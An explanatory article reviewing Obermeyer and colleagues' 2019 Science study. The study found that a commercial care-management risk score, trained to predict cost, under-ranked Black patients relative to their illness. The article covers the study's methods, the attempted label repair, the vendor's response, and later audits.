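# Obermeyer et al.'s 2019 Study of Racial Bias in a Health-Care Algorithm

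## How hospitals chose patients for extra care, and how the study was set up

Many American hospitals run programmes that give their sickest patients extra help, and many use commercial software to decide who gets in. In October 2019 four researchers published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of one such product, in the journal *Science*. They were Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, Brian Powers of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, Christine Vogeli of Massachusetts General Hospital, also in Boston, and Sendhil Mullainathan of the University of Chicago. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the software predicted what patients would cost rather than how ill they would be.

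### Extra care for a few patients

The extra help is usually called high-risk care management. A patient with both diabetes and heart disease, for example, uses the hospital system repeatedly. Mullainathan (2019), in *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, a talk to a conference on law and data, said that a programme gives such a patient a phone number to call, where someone who already knows the case can say whether to come in at once or just change a dose. Hong, Siegel and Ferris (2014), in *Caring for High-Need, High-Cost Patients*, compared 18 programmes that they considered successful. Most built a small team around a care manager, typically a nurse, who was in touch with each patient weekly to monthly, mostly by phone.

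Places in extra-care programmes are scarce because staff are scarce. Kodner (2015), in *Managing high-risk patients*, describes a programme that Massachusetts General Hospital started in 2006 for people on Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers those over 65. Twelve case managers worked in the primary care practices, and each looked after roughly 180 to 220 patients. Of the practices' 15,230 Medicare patients, only 2,619, about one in six, met the programme's criteria. They were very sick, with an average of 3.4 hospital stays a year and more than 12 medicines each.

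How much a patient loses by missing out depends on how well the programmes work, and the evidence on that is mixed. Obermeyer and colleagues describe them as widely considered effective at improving health and cutting costs. But Hong and colleagues reported that while many programmes improved quality or reduced emergency and hospital care, their effect on total costs varied. The Massachusetts General programme did save Medicare a substantial amount.

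### Why hospitals bought risk scores

Under fee-for-service, the traditional American arrangement, an insurer pays for each visit and procedure, so a hospital loses income when it keeps a patient out of the emergency room. A risk-based contract instead makes a hospital or doctors' group responsible for the total cost of a defined set of patients. If those patients cost less than expected, the provider keeps some of the savings. In stricter contracts, which carry "downside risk", it also bears part of the loss if they cost more.

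Hospitals and doctors often sign such contracts together as accountable care organisations. By 2018 there were more than 1,000 of these organisations, covering an estimated 33 million people, according to Medical Xpress' *Geisel study finds downside risk contracts still less common for ACOs* (2019). The share of contracts with downside risk, however, had grown only modestly. In materials quoted in Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, Obermeyer et al. explained that hospitals had adopted risk-scoring software to help them manage these contracts. A hospital that pays for avoidable emergencies has a reason to identify patients at risk of one early.

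Hospitals can choose patients for extra care using risk-prediction software, recent hospital stays or doctors' referrals, and Hong and colleagues describe the weaknesses of each. Choosing people who were recently in hospital misses high-risk patients who were not. Doctors refer patients who are hard to manage, but these are not necessarily the ones at highest risk. Software covers everyone with claims on file, but it depends on those claims being complete and may overlook patients whose problems are largely social or psychological. Hong and colleagues advised combining software with human judgement, which is roughly what the hospital in the study did.

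### From benefit to need

Ideally, a hospital would know how much better each patient would fare with the programme than without it. No one can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so estimating this difference is a hard problem in causal inference. Hospitals avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. If that is true, ranking patients by need also ranks them by benefit, so hospitals can predict need from past records instead of estimating the programme's effect on each patient.

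The assumption that patients with the greatest needs benefit most from extra care is plausible but not obviously right. Some patients may be too ill for a nurse's phone calls to help much, while someone with moderately severe, badly controlled diabetes might gain a lot. At least one programme in the comparison by Hong and colleagues, Genesys HealthWorks in Michigan, deliberately looked for patients with intermediate costs rather than the most expensive ones. Obermeyer and colleagues accepted the assumption without testing it, as the hospitals had, and asked whether the scores ranked patients by need.

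### What went into the algorithm and what came out

The algorithm uses one year of each patient's insurance claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to an insurer. These give the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medicines, and detailed costs. They also include details such as the number of X-rays or visits to a cardiologist. The developers excluded race from the inputs. The algorithm produces a risk score, which the hospital used to rank its patients from lowest to highest risk.

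To build a tool like this, developers take old records in which the following year is already known and fit the algorithm to predict a variable from that year, called the label. Here the label was total medical spending in the coming year. Hospitals wanted to know about health needs, but claims databases don't record health need, so spending served as a proxy, a measurable variable that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly. In his talk, Mullainathan advised asking exactly which variable an algorithm predicts, since a name like "hiring algorithm" or "health algorithm" doesn't specify it.

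Spending was a reasonable choice, because sick people do cost more on average, claims record costs well, and the programmes exist partly to save money. It was also the usual choice. *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016), published by the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, compared tools from ten vendors and other sources on a sample of one million insured people. It tested the forward-looking models by giving them claims from 2012 and comparing their predictions with the same people's costs in 2013. The tools came from companies, universities and a federal agency, and included the algorithm in the Science study.

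Hileman and Steele warned against relying on a single overall statistic to judge accuracy. They also checked whether each model's predictions were too high or too low for particular groups, which they sorted by medical condition, age and sex, cost, generosity of insurance and region, but not by race. Because they measured the models against cost throughout, even a breakdown by race would have shown only whether the models predicted Black patients' spending correctly.

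Press reports identify the algorithm as Impact Pro, an Optum product. Hileman and Steele note that, besides a risk score, Impact Pro calculated the probability that a patient would be hospitalized. They left such predictions out of their comparison and used only the traditional risk score.

### Seventy million and two hundred million

Published figures for how many people the software affects differ considerably, mostly because they count different things. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions*, a January 2019 conference abstract on the study, put the number at over 70 million for this algorithm alone. The Science article's figure of roughly 200 million people a year is an industry estimate for the whole class of commercial risk-prediction tools. The article gives only "millions of patients" for the algorithm itself.

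Between the two publications, Mullainathan gave another figure in his talk, over 120 million, for several vendors' tools combined. In the press, KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) and PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* both give 100 million for the one product, while Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* correctly applies the 200 million figure to the wider class of tools. All these figures are counts of people whose records go through the software, not of people who lost a place in a programme. Most of the people counted would be nowhere near the top of the ranking.

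### The hospital's rule

The study took place at one large academic hospital, which the authors do not name. The hospital ran the scores during each enrolment period for its care management programme and applied two cut-offs:

| Position in the ranking | What happened |
|---|---|
| Above the 97th percentile (the top 3%) | The system identified the patient for enrolment automatically |
| Above the 55th percentile, up to the 97th | The patient's primary care doctor received the referral, with background data, and considered whether the programme would help |
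| 55th percentile or below | The score prompted no action |

The score strongly influenced which patients were considered, but automatic identification did not guarantee a place. Enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the study's observations, less than half the share with scores above the upper cut-off. Some of the gap comes from administrative conditions: which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home, and whether their insurance cover had been continuous. Doctors' decisions explain some of it too.

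### The patients and the data

The authors took all the hospital's primary care patients under risk-based contracts from 2013 to 2015 and compared the 6,079 who were Black with the 43,539 who were White. Many patients appear in more than one year, so the data cover about 100,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient observed for one calendar year). The patients' average age was 51, and 63% were women. Commercial insurance covered 71% and Medicare the rest.

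The researchers identified race from hospital records of how patients described themselves. They counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, even if the person also gave another identity, and counted as White only those who gave no other race or ethnicity. This makes the comparison clean, but the researchers acknowledge that it provides no information about people with overlapping identities. The study was also limited to one hospital and to patients with insurance, so lack of coverage could not explain any difference in spending between the groups.

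The study was unusual because the team had access to the data behind a commercial algorithm. Such algorithms are normally trade secrets, so researchers have to test them from outside. Mullainathan had used that approach to study hiring, sending employers thousands of résumés that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or White. An experiment like that can measure a gap in how employers respond, but it cannot show the reasoning behind their responses. At the hospital, the team had the algorithm's input claims data, the label it was trained to predict, its scores, and records of patients' later health. The scores and health records would have been enough to find a disparity, but the team needed the inputs and the label to explain it.

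The researchers did not get this access through the manufacturer. They report that they had no contact with the company until the analysis was complete, that it paid them nothing, and that no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. A grant from the National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation funded the work. Privacy rules prevented the team from releasing the patient records, so it released its code with a synthetic dataset that imitates them.

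### The test for bias

Researchers have proposed several definitions of a fair score, and they conflict. One is calibration across race, which holds when Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. With R for the score, Y for the outcome of interest and E for the average, the condition is:

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

Other definitions of fairness compare people who had the same outcome. One requires that, among people who turn out to need care, the average score be the same in both groups. A third approach, statistical parity, compares the groups' overall rates of selection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that for yes-or-no outcomes, a score can be calibrated and also have equal group averages among people with the same outcome only if it predicts perfectly or the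 outcome is equally common in both groups. Hospital data rarely come close to meeting either condition. In this sample, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions (long-term illnesses recorded as active in a given year), compared with 1.2 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues therefore had to choose, and they chose calibration because it fits how hospitals use the score. A hospital treats two patients with the same score alike, so the score should mean the same thing for both.

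The formula does not specify the outcome Y, and a score can pass the test for one outcome and fail it for another. Obermeyer and his colleagues ran the test twice, first with the next year's costs, taken from insurance claims, and then with the next year's health. Their main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions. They also used laboratory results and vital signs, such as blood sugar and blood pressure, which show how severe an illness is. Hospitals were using the score to find patients with complex health needs, which is the case for testing it against health, even though its developers never trained it to meet that standard. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, a November 2026 paper that audits the commercial score again, is explicit about this mismatch. It first converts the score into a predicted level of illness, and describes the result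 as a reading of a cost score, "not how it was deployed".

Because the score helped decide who entered the programme, the programme itself could have distorted the results. If it quickly made people healthier, high-scoring patients would look less sick by the end of the year than the algorithm had implied, even if the prediction was sound. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind on their health measures.

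## What the study found in October 2019

### Sicker at the same score

Black and White patients at the hospital were not equally ill when they had the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the system identified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference Obermeyer and colleagues put at 26.3%. Average scores alone would not have revealed the problem, since Black patients' mean score was at the 52nd percentile and White patients' at the 50th.

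A count of conditions is an imperfect measure of health. It gives mild and severe illness the same weight, and it includes only diagnosed conditions, so it may miss illness in people who get less care. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure (the upper number in a reading) was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

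The researchers extrapolated from earlier trials and long-term studies of other populations to calculate that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar. These figures are not based on deaths observed at the hospital. The evidence is stronger for some illnesses than others. Doctors had recorded uncomplicated diabetes in 22% of Black patient-years and 8% of White ones, but average LDL ("bad") cholesterol in the whole sample was almost identical in the two groups.

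### The swapping simulation

To work out how this affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated a ranking with no health gap at the cut-off. They took a White patient above the cut-off and a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the White patient was healthier. They repeated this until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy.

Suppose eight patients compete for four places, and the algorithm ranks them like this:

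| Rank by score | Patient | Race | Active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | White | 5 |
| 2 | B | Black | 6 |
| 3 | C | White | 3 |
| 4 | D | White | 2 |
| 5 | E | White | 5 |
| 6 | F | Black | 5 |
| 7 | G | Black | 4 |
| 8 | H | Black | 1 |

The top four patients get places, and one of them is Black. The first comparison is between D, the healthiest White patient above the line, and F, the sickest Black patient below it. D has two conditions and F has five, so they swap. C, who has three conditions, then swaps with G, who has four. The remaining pair is A, with five conditions, and H, with one. The White patient in this pair is sicker, so the swapping stops, with Black patients holding three of the four places.

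In the hospital's data, applying the same procedure at the 97th percentile raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It also raised the Black share at every other cut-off above the 50th percentile.

The simulation measures the size of the bias, but a hospital could not use it to enrol patients, because it relies on illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to predict. It also gives White patients' places to Black patients but never the reverse. In the example, patient E, who is White and has five conditions, is never considered, while G gets in with four. Ranking all eight patients by illness would give the places to A, B, E and F, so half would go to Black patients instead of three quarters. The 46.5% is therefore probably higher than the share that a perfect ranking by illness would produce.

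### Equal costs, unequal illness

Developers had trained the algorithm to predict health-care costs, and its scores were roughly calibrated for cost across race. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and White patients had costs of $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Someone who tested the scores only against cost would have concluded that they were fair.

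The gap in health arises because the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same amount of illness. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Some illnesses are more expensive to treat than others, so the researchers also held the specific conditions constant, and the difference was still $1,144. If two patients have the same predicted cost, but the health system typically spends less on one of them for each illness, that patient is probably sicker. More accurate cost predictions would not help, because they would reproduce the difference in spending more closely.

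It may seem odd, then, that Black patients at the hospital cost more on average: $8,442 a year against $7,540. The reason is that they were considerably sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. A rough calculation reconciles the figures. Let b be the extra yearly cost of one more condition, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for everyone. The difference in average cost is then:

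0.7 × b − $1,801 = $902

This makes b about $3,900. By this estimate, Black patients' additional illness would have raised their average cost by about $2,700, but lower spending at each level of illness reduced that increase by $1,801. Their higher average cost also explains why their average score was slightly higher than White patients'. That score was still far too low for their level of illness.

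### Why spending differs

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad explanations, based on earlier research rather than their own data. One is poverty. Everyone in the study had insurance, but an insured patient can still struggle to reach a clinic, take time off work or find child care. The other is race itself, through discrimination, distrust or poor communication between doctors and patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or White doctor. Significantly more patients took up recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. They also cite studies of how doctors perceive Black patients differently, including their tolerance for pain, and of distrust after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

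Black and white patients at the hospital differed in the kind of care they received as well as the amount. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than white patients (4.31 against 4.94) but more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19) and more days in hospital (0.78 against 0.50). They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency care and dialysis.

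National figures show a similar pattern. *US Health Care Spending by Race and Ethnicity, 2002-2016* (Dieleman, Murray and colleagues, 2021) estimated age-adjusted spending in 2016 at $7,361 per Black person and $8,141 per White person. Compared with the average for the whole population, spending on Black people was 26% lower for ambulatory care (care without a hospital stay), but 19% higher for inpatient care and 12% higher for emergency care. These differences by type of care persisted after the researchers controlled for how much disease each group had.

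*Trends in Health Care Use Among Black and White Persons* (Dickman, Gaffney and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence that poverty is not the main cause of the spending gap. In surveys from 2014 to 2019, annual spending per person was $992 lower for Black people than for White people after adjustment for age and sex. Income and insurance together accounted for most of Black people's additional emergency visits and hospital days, but adjusting for them widened the spending gap to $1,251. The gap also remained among adults with private insurance, which most of the hospital's patients had.

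In *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization*, Wallace, Lollo and colleagues (2022) studied nearly two million people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, in three states. Medicaid patients pay little or nothing for care, so their ability to pay should matter less. But spending on Black adults was still $413 a year lower than on White adults with similar recorded health, age and place of residence. The gap was $317 among patients who also had the same usual doctor or clinic.

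The Medicaid results differ from the hospital's in one respect. Black enrollees cost less than White enrollees at nearly every level of the spending score that Wallace and colleagues built. This is probably because their score used diagnoses and demographic details but no past spending, whereas the commercial algorithm's inputs included detailed past costs. Those costs reflect any tendency for the health system to spend less on a patient, so the commercial score could account for lower spending on Black patients without any information about race.

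In *Health Care Expenditures for Black and White US Adults* (2023), Dean, Zhang and colleagues compared people living under similar economic conditions. They found that spending on Black adults was equal to or lower than spending on White adults only in areas with racial and economic equity and equitable access to insurance. This finding suggests that the national gap varies by area, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that better local conditions simply close a shortfall in spending on Black adults.

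Lower spending does not always mean that someone has missed care they needed. Dickman and colleagues point out that the spending gap could reflect too little care for Black people, too much for White people, or both. On the highest estimate of wasteful care in the United States, overuse could explain about half of the gap, but only if all of it occurred among White patients. Other research finds that disadvantaged patients receive low-value care too. The distinction matters less for the algorithm, because cost is a misleading guide to relative need in either case.

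### Three labels compared

If the label caused the bias, a different label should reduce it. The researchers trained three new models on a random two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. All three models excluded race and differed only in the label they were trained to predict: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

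Avoidable cost is a natural thing to predict because care management programmes reduce spending mainly by preventing medical crises, and they tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. The table shows who was in the top 3% of each model's ranking, and what share of the whole test group's costs and illnesses they accounted for.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
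|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for about 40% more of the illness and about a quarter less of the spending. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models' performance as notably similar, which slightly overstates the similarity, since a hospital responsible for its patients' total costs might well care about the difference in spending. But the share of avoidable costs, which a programme has the best chance of reducing, fell only from 18.7% to 18.2%. The avoidable-cost model looks like a good compromise for a hospital with a budget to protect, because it did best on avoidable costs and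 still raised the Black share by half.

The November 2026 audit *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* repeated part of this comparison on the synthetic data released with the study. When read as a prediction of illness, the commercial score underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.65 conditions more than White patients'. The audit traced this gap to two sources. First, the score underestimated illness for both races among patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and Black patients were more often in this group (49% of Black patient-years, against 33% of White ones). Second, within this group, the score underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'.

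They then trained two models that differed only in their label. The gap between Black and White patients was 0.47 conditions smaller with the health label than with the cost label, but a gap of 0.13 remained. The cost-trained model also overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions relative to men, which a check by race alone would miss. These results support the original finding but do not test it on new patients, because the data are synthetic.

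### What the 46.5% figure does not mean

The rise in the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5% comes from the swapping simulation, which involved no retraining. Accounts of the study often attribute it to a change of label. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, for instance, write that predicting illness instead of cost would have raised the share to 46.5%. When the researchers changed the label, the Black share of the top 3% was 26.7%, compared with 14.1% for their own cost model. The 84% reduction in bias they also reported comes from the manufacturer's national data and measures excess illness rather than the racial make-up of the group selected.

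Readers can easily mistake the 46.5% figure for the result of changing the label. In the abstract, Obermeyer and colleagues write that "remedying this disparity" would produce the increase, without mentioning the simulation. Mic's *Popular health care algorithm shows bias against Black patients, study finds* quotes the figure and follows it immediately with Obermeyer's remark that the bias is fixable by changing what the algorithm predicts. Both quotations are accurate, but together they suggest that changing the label would achieve 46.5%. In its summary, NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, links the rise to equal levels of illness among patients enrolled automatically and reports the effect of a new model separately.

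The abstract's phrase "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" can also mislead. The figure is the percentage of automatically identified patients who were Black, not the percentage of Black patients who got help, which would be far smaller.

### Whether doctors corrected the scores

Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could have made up for the algorithm's errors. To find out whether they did, the researchers compared the patients actually enrolled with groups of the same size chosen by four simulated rules. Two kept the real enrolment rate within each percentile of the commercial score and changed only which patients were picked. The other two ignored the commercial score and used the researchers' own models.

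| How patients were chosen | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score band | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Sickest by prediction within each score band | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Sickest by prediction overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

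Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even that may overstate the correction. They report a p-value of 0.83 for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%, so chance could easily account for it. Their table of patient characteristics also lists the Black share of the programme as 18.2%, which would remove the difference. The enrolled patients accounted for no more illness than patients chosen at random within score bands would have.

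This doesn't show that the doctors chose badly. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules and other influences that the simulations left out, and doctors may have passed over very sick patients whom the programme was unlikely to help. But the third row of the table shows that choosing the patients with the worst predicted health, without changing how many patients came from each score band, would have raised the Black share to 26.9% and nearly doubled the share of illness that the programme reached.

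## The vendor's response, the attempted repair and later tests

### The manufacturer repeats the analysis

After completing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues took the results to the algorithm's manufacturer. The company repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores.

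The company's result is the best evidence that the problem was not limited to one hospital. The company had good reason to hope for a different result, and it had data on about 75 times as many people as the hospital study. Its test was narrower in one respect, because it included no Medicare patients, who made up more than a quarter of the hospital's patients.

The figure of 48,772 is a total, presumably of the extra conditions Black patients had compared with White patients at the same score, added up across all scores. If a tenth of the patients were Black, it would come to about 0.13 extra conditions per Black patient. That average is much smaller than the gap of one condition at the hospital's 97th percentile, but most people in a national insurance database are fairly healthy and score nowhere near the top. The total therefore doesn't show how large the gap was among the patients a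 programme might select.

### A label that combined health and cost

The researchers and the company then looked for a fix together. They kept the same patients, the same inputs (still without race) and the same training process, and changed only the label. In place of future cost they used an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost, so illness could raise a patient's score even if the patient was likely to cost little. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758:

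(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 = 0.84

This is the 84% reduction in bias that press reports often quote. About a sixth of the excess remained, which is unsurprising because the label still included cost. The 84% figure does not show how well the combined score predicted spending, which a hospital responsible for its patients' costs would want to know.

In the journal Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), Obermeyer said that the software engineering in such repairs is easy, because "you just rerun the algorithm with another variable". He said the hard part is deciding what that variable should be.

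### Whether the repair reached hospitals

The combined label was only an experiment. In October 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues were still setting up an unpaid collaboration with the company to build a predictor that covered several dimensions of health. They hoped the company would include it in a future version. Scientific American also described the work as under way. Optum does not appear to have reported finishing the repair since then, so it is unclear whether its customers ever received scores trained on a different label.

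Obermeyer (2024) told the Senate Finance Committee in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". He was writing about a family of algorithms from public and private developers and did not name Impact Pro, so this doesn't prove that Optum left its product unchanged. He added that many developers still presented predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". In a June 2026 KFF podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, he discussed the industry's progress since the study.

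### A cost model that predicted cost

UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, did not dispute the numbers. In a statement reported by Government Technology, it said the researchers had confirmed that its cost model predicted cost very well, as designed. It added that Impact Pro also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. Optum told Nature that the study's conclusion was "misleading" because hospitals should use the cost model with many other kinds of information, especially the doctor's expertise. In an email to Undark, Optum spokesperson Tyler Mason said the study "grossly mischaracterized" the algorithm based on one health system's incorrect use of it.

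The point about predicting cost is true, and the study had already reported it. The disagreement is about the score's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues write that the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs so that hospitals could choose patients for a programme, while Optum calls it a cost-prediction tool. But Optum also said it intended the cost model to help select patients for such programmes. Its complaint about incorrect use therefore makes most sense as an objection to how heavily the hospital relied on the score, rather than to the hospital using it at all.

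Doctors' choices at this hospital barely changed the racial mix of the programme, which suggests that relying on them is a weak safeguard. The score also prompted no referral for anyone at or below the 55th percentile, and a doctor's expertise is little help to patients who are never brought to the doctor's attention. The company's argument about the 600 clinical measures is stronger, because the study tested only the risk score and can't show how a hospital that used everything in Impact Pro would have done.

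Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC Health Insights, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one medical centre had used it. In Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, she said that good practice uses several kinds of information besides cost, and that abandoning such tools would be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". Both the tool and its use probably contributed. The difference in illness at equal scores comes from the tool, since the company found it in national data. How many patients miss out as a result depends on each hospital's rules, and the study measured this at only one hospital.

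Other hospitals, however, were using scores in similar ways. The news site STAT investigated the practice in October 2020. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Study* (2020) reports that STAT found the same problem in multiple algorithms at hospitals across the country.

Burghard also described the product as a rules-based system, not artificial intelligence. That makes little difference here, because any method that ranks patients by expected cost has the same weakness.

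Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that auditors should compare an algorithm with human decisions before they assume it makes matters worse. In unpublished work on public health, criminal justice and education, his team had found that algorithms were biased, but less so than people. The hospital's data can't show whether the same is true of care management, because its doctors mostly considered patients the score had already picked out, and nobody observed whom they would have chosen without it.

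### Saving money, and doing some good

High costs are not always avoidable, which weakens the case for using a cost score in care management programmes that exist partly to save money. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, advise hospitals to check whether a high score comes from one very severe condition, such as haemophilia, or from several conditions. A care manager may be able to prevent very little of the spending on a patient with haemophilia. A hospital that wants savings should focus on avoidable costs, and predicting those instead would also have selected more Black patients.

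A harder objection is that the patients with the greatest need may not benefit most from the program. The study's standard of fairness, that patients with equal scores should be equally ill, depends on the hospitals' untested assumption that sicker patients benefit more. If that assumption is wrong, ranking patients by illness would also give places to the wrong people, and the effect of a better label on Black patients' health would be unknown. A proper test would compare similar patients with and without a place, ideally assigned by lottery, and check whether the sicker ones gained more.

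The laboratory results offer a partial answer. At the same score, Black patients had worse blood sugar and blood pressure readings than White patients. Doctors can treat both problems, and a patient with severe diabetes risks catastrophic complications if blood sugar stays high. Black patients therefore had more recorded illness overall and more of the kind that closer attention might improve.

### Illness that no one has recorded

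The study's main measure of health, a count of diagnosed conditions, depends on access to care, as cost does. If Black patients have less access, the count probably misses more of their illness, which would make the true gap in health between Black and White patients at the same score larger than the study reported.

The count could also overstate Black patients' illness relative to White patients'. Black patients at the hospital had more emergency visits and spent more days as inpatients, and staff may record more diagnoses during a hospital stay than during a short clinic visit. Undercounting seems more likely to be the larger effect, since Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, where doctors find and follow most long-term illness, but the count alone isn't enough to confirm this.

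Laboratory values help because a blood test measures blood sugar whether or not anyone has diagnosed diabetes. But a result exists only if someone ordered the test. If doctors tested Black patients only once they were visibly ill, the average result would exaggerate the gap. Blood pressure is the measure least prone to this bias, because clinics take it from nearly everyone, and it showed a gap in the same direction as the other measures.

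### Ruha Benjamin's reply in the same issue

Alongside the study, Science published *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary by Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of African American studies at Princeton University. Benjamin praised the researchers for showing how an apparently harmless choice of label can have life-threatening results, but disagreed with how they explained this.

Benjamin asks readers to imagine a modern risk tool assessing Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 with pain and bleeding. The tool predicts the cost of her care. Hospitals have usually spent far less on Black patients, so it underestimates how much attention she needs. The staff discharge her. By the time she returns, the cancer has advanced, and she dies. The real Lacks also died, after treatment in a segregated ward. Benjamin argues that the software can lead to the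 same outcome without a segregated ward, because it learns from records shaped by segregation and unequal care. She calls such systems the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws and customs that enforced segregation.

Benjamin also objects to the study's language. She writes that Black patients do not so much "cost less" as they are "valued less". The researchers had attributed lower use of care to "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health system, and she thinks they should have called it racism. They also mentioned Black patients' reduced trust, but she would rather discuss the medical industry's lack of trustworthiness. She also objects to the name "Tuskegee study" because it omits the US Public Health Service, which was responsible for the study and is named in its official title.

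None of this contradicts the measurements, and Benjamin is more certain about the cause of the spending gap than the hospital's data justify. But she is right that the repair is limited, because a new label changes who gets a nurse's phone number without changing the unequal care that made the old label misleading. She worries that talk of biased algorithms will distract from that inequality. She wants developers to move from tools that assess individual patients' risk to tools that assess how institutions produce that risk.

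Obermeyer was blunter in his later Senate testimony than in the 2019 article. He attributed the lower spending to "discrimination and barriers to access" and said the same problem affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients.

### Tests on other patients

In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey* (2019), Moninder Singh and Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy of IBM Research looked for the same bias in a nationally representative federal survey of Americans living outside institutions. They trained a model on people surveyed in 2014 and 2015 to predict who would be in the most expensive tenth the following year, then applied it to a new group surveyed in 2015 and 2016. The model flagged 10.7% of White people and only 6.8% of Black people, and the Black people it flagged were sicker than the White people it flagged.

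They also tried a repair that keeps the cost label. Called reweighing, it gives some training records more influence than others, so that race and high cost are no longer associated in the weighted data. The weight for a record is:

P(race) × P(cost group) / P(race and cost group)

In the training data, 6.8% of Black people were in the top tenth for cost, so each of these high-cost people's records gets a weight of about 1.5 (10 / 6.8). A high-cost White person's record gets a weight slightly below 1. The table compares the people flagged by each version of the model.

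| | White, original model | Black, original model | White, after reweighing | Black, after reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group flagged | 10.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 11% |
| Average chronic conditions | 4.89 | 5.18 | 4.96 | 4.84 |
| Emergency visits the next year | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Nights in hospital the next year | 1.32 | 2.58 | 1.41 | 2.33 |

Reweighing lowered accuracy only slightly, from about 73% to 71% on a measure that gives equal weight to high-cost people and everyone else. It closed the gap in chronic conditions but left most of the gap in hospital nights.

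The survey supports the original finding less clearly than Singh and Ramamurthy suggest. They describe Black people as sicker on almost every measure, but in the full sample Black people reported fewer chronic conditions on average (1.8 against 1.97), even though they rated their own health as worse. Some of the difference in who the model flagged may therefore reflect recorded illness or age rather than bias. Unlike the commercial algorithm, their model used race as an input, so it could learn directly that Black people tend to have lower health-care costs.

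The one test that found no gap came from a competitor. Erica Rode and Hans Leida work for Milliman, an actuarial firm that sells its own risk scores. They scored Medicare patients using claims from 2016 and counted their chronic conditions in 2017, comparing 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, White patients had an average of 21.7 conditions and Black patients 21.5. In a second model both groups had 22.1. (These counts use a much broader list of conditions than the hospital study did.)

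Both Milliman models predict cost, so this result seems to contradict the claim by Obermeyer and colleagues that accurate cost prediction "necessarily means being racially biased on health". Rode and Leida think the main reason is that their models exclude past costs and most information about procedures. That is plausible, because a model without data on past spending has to rely more on diagnoses.

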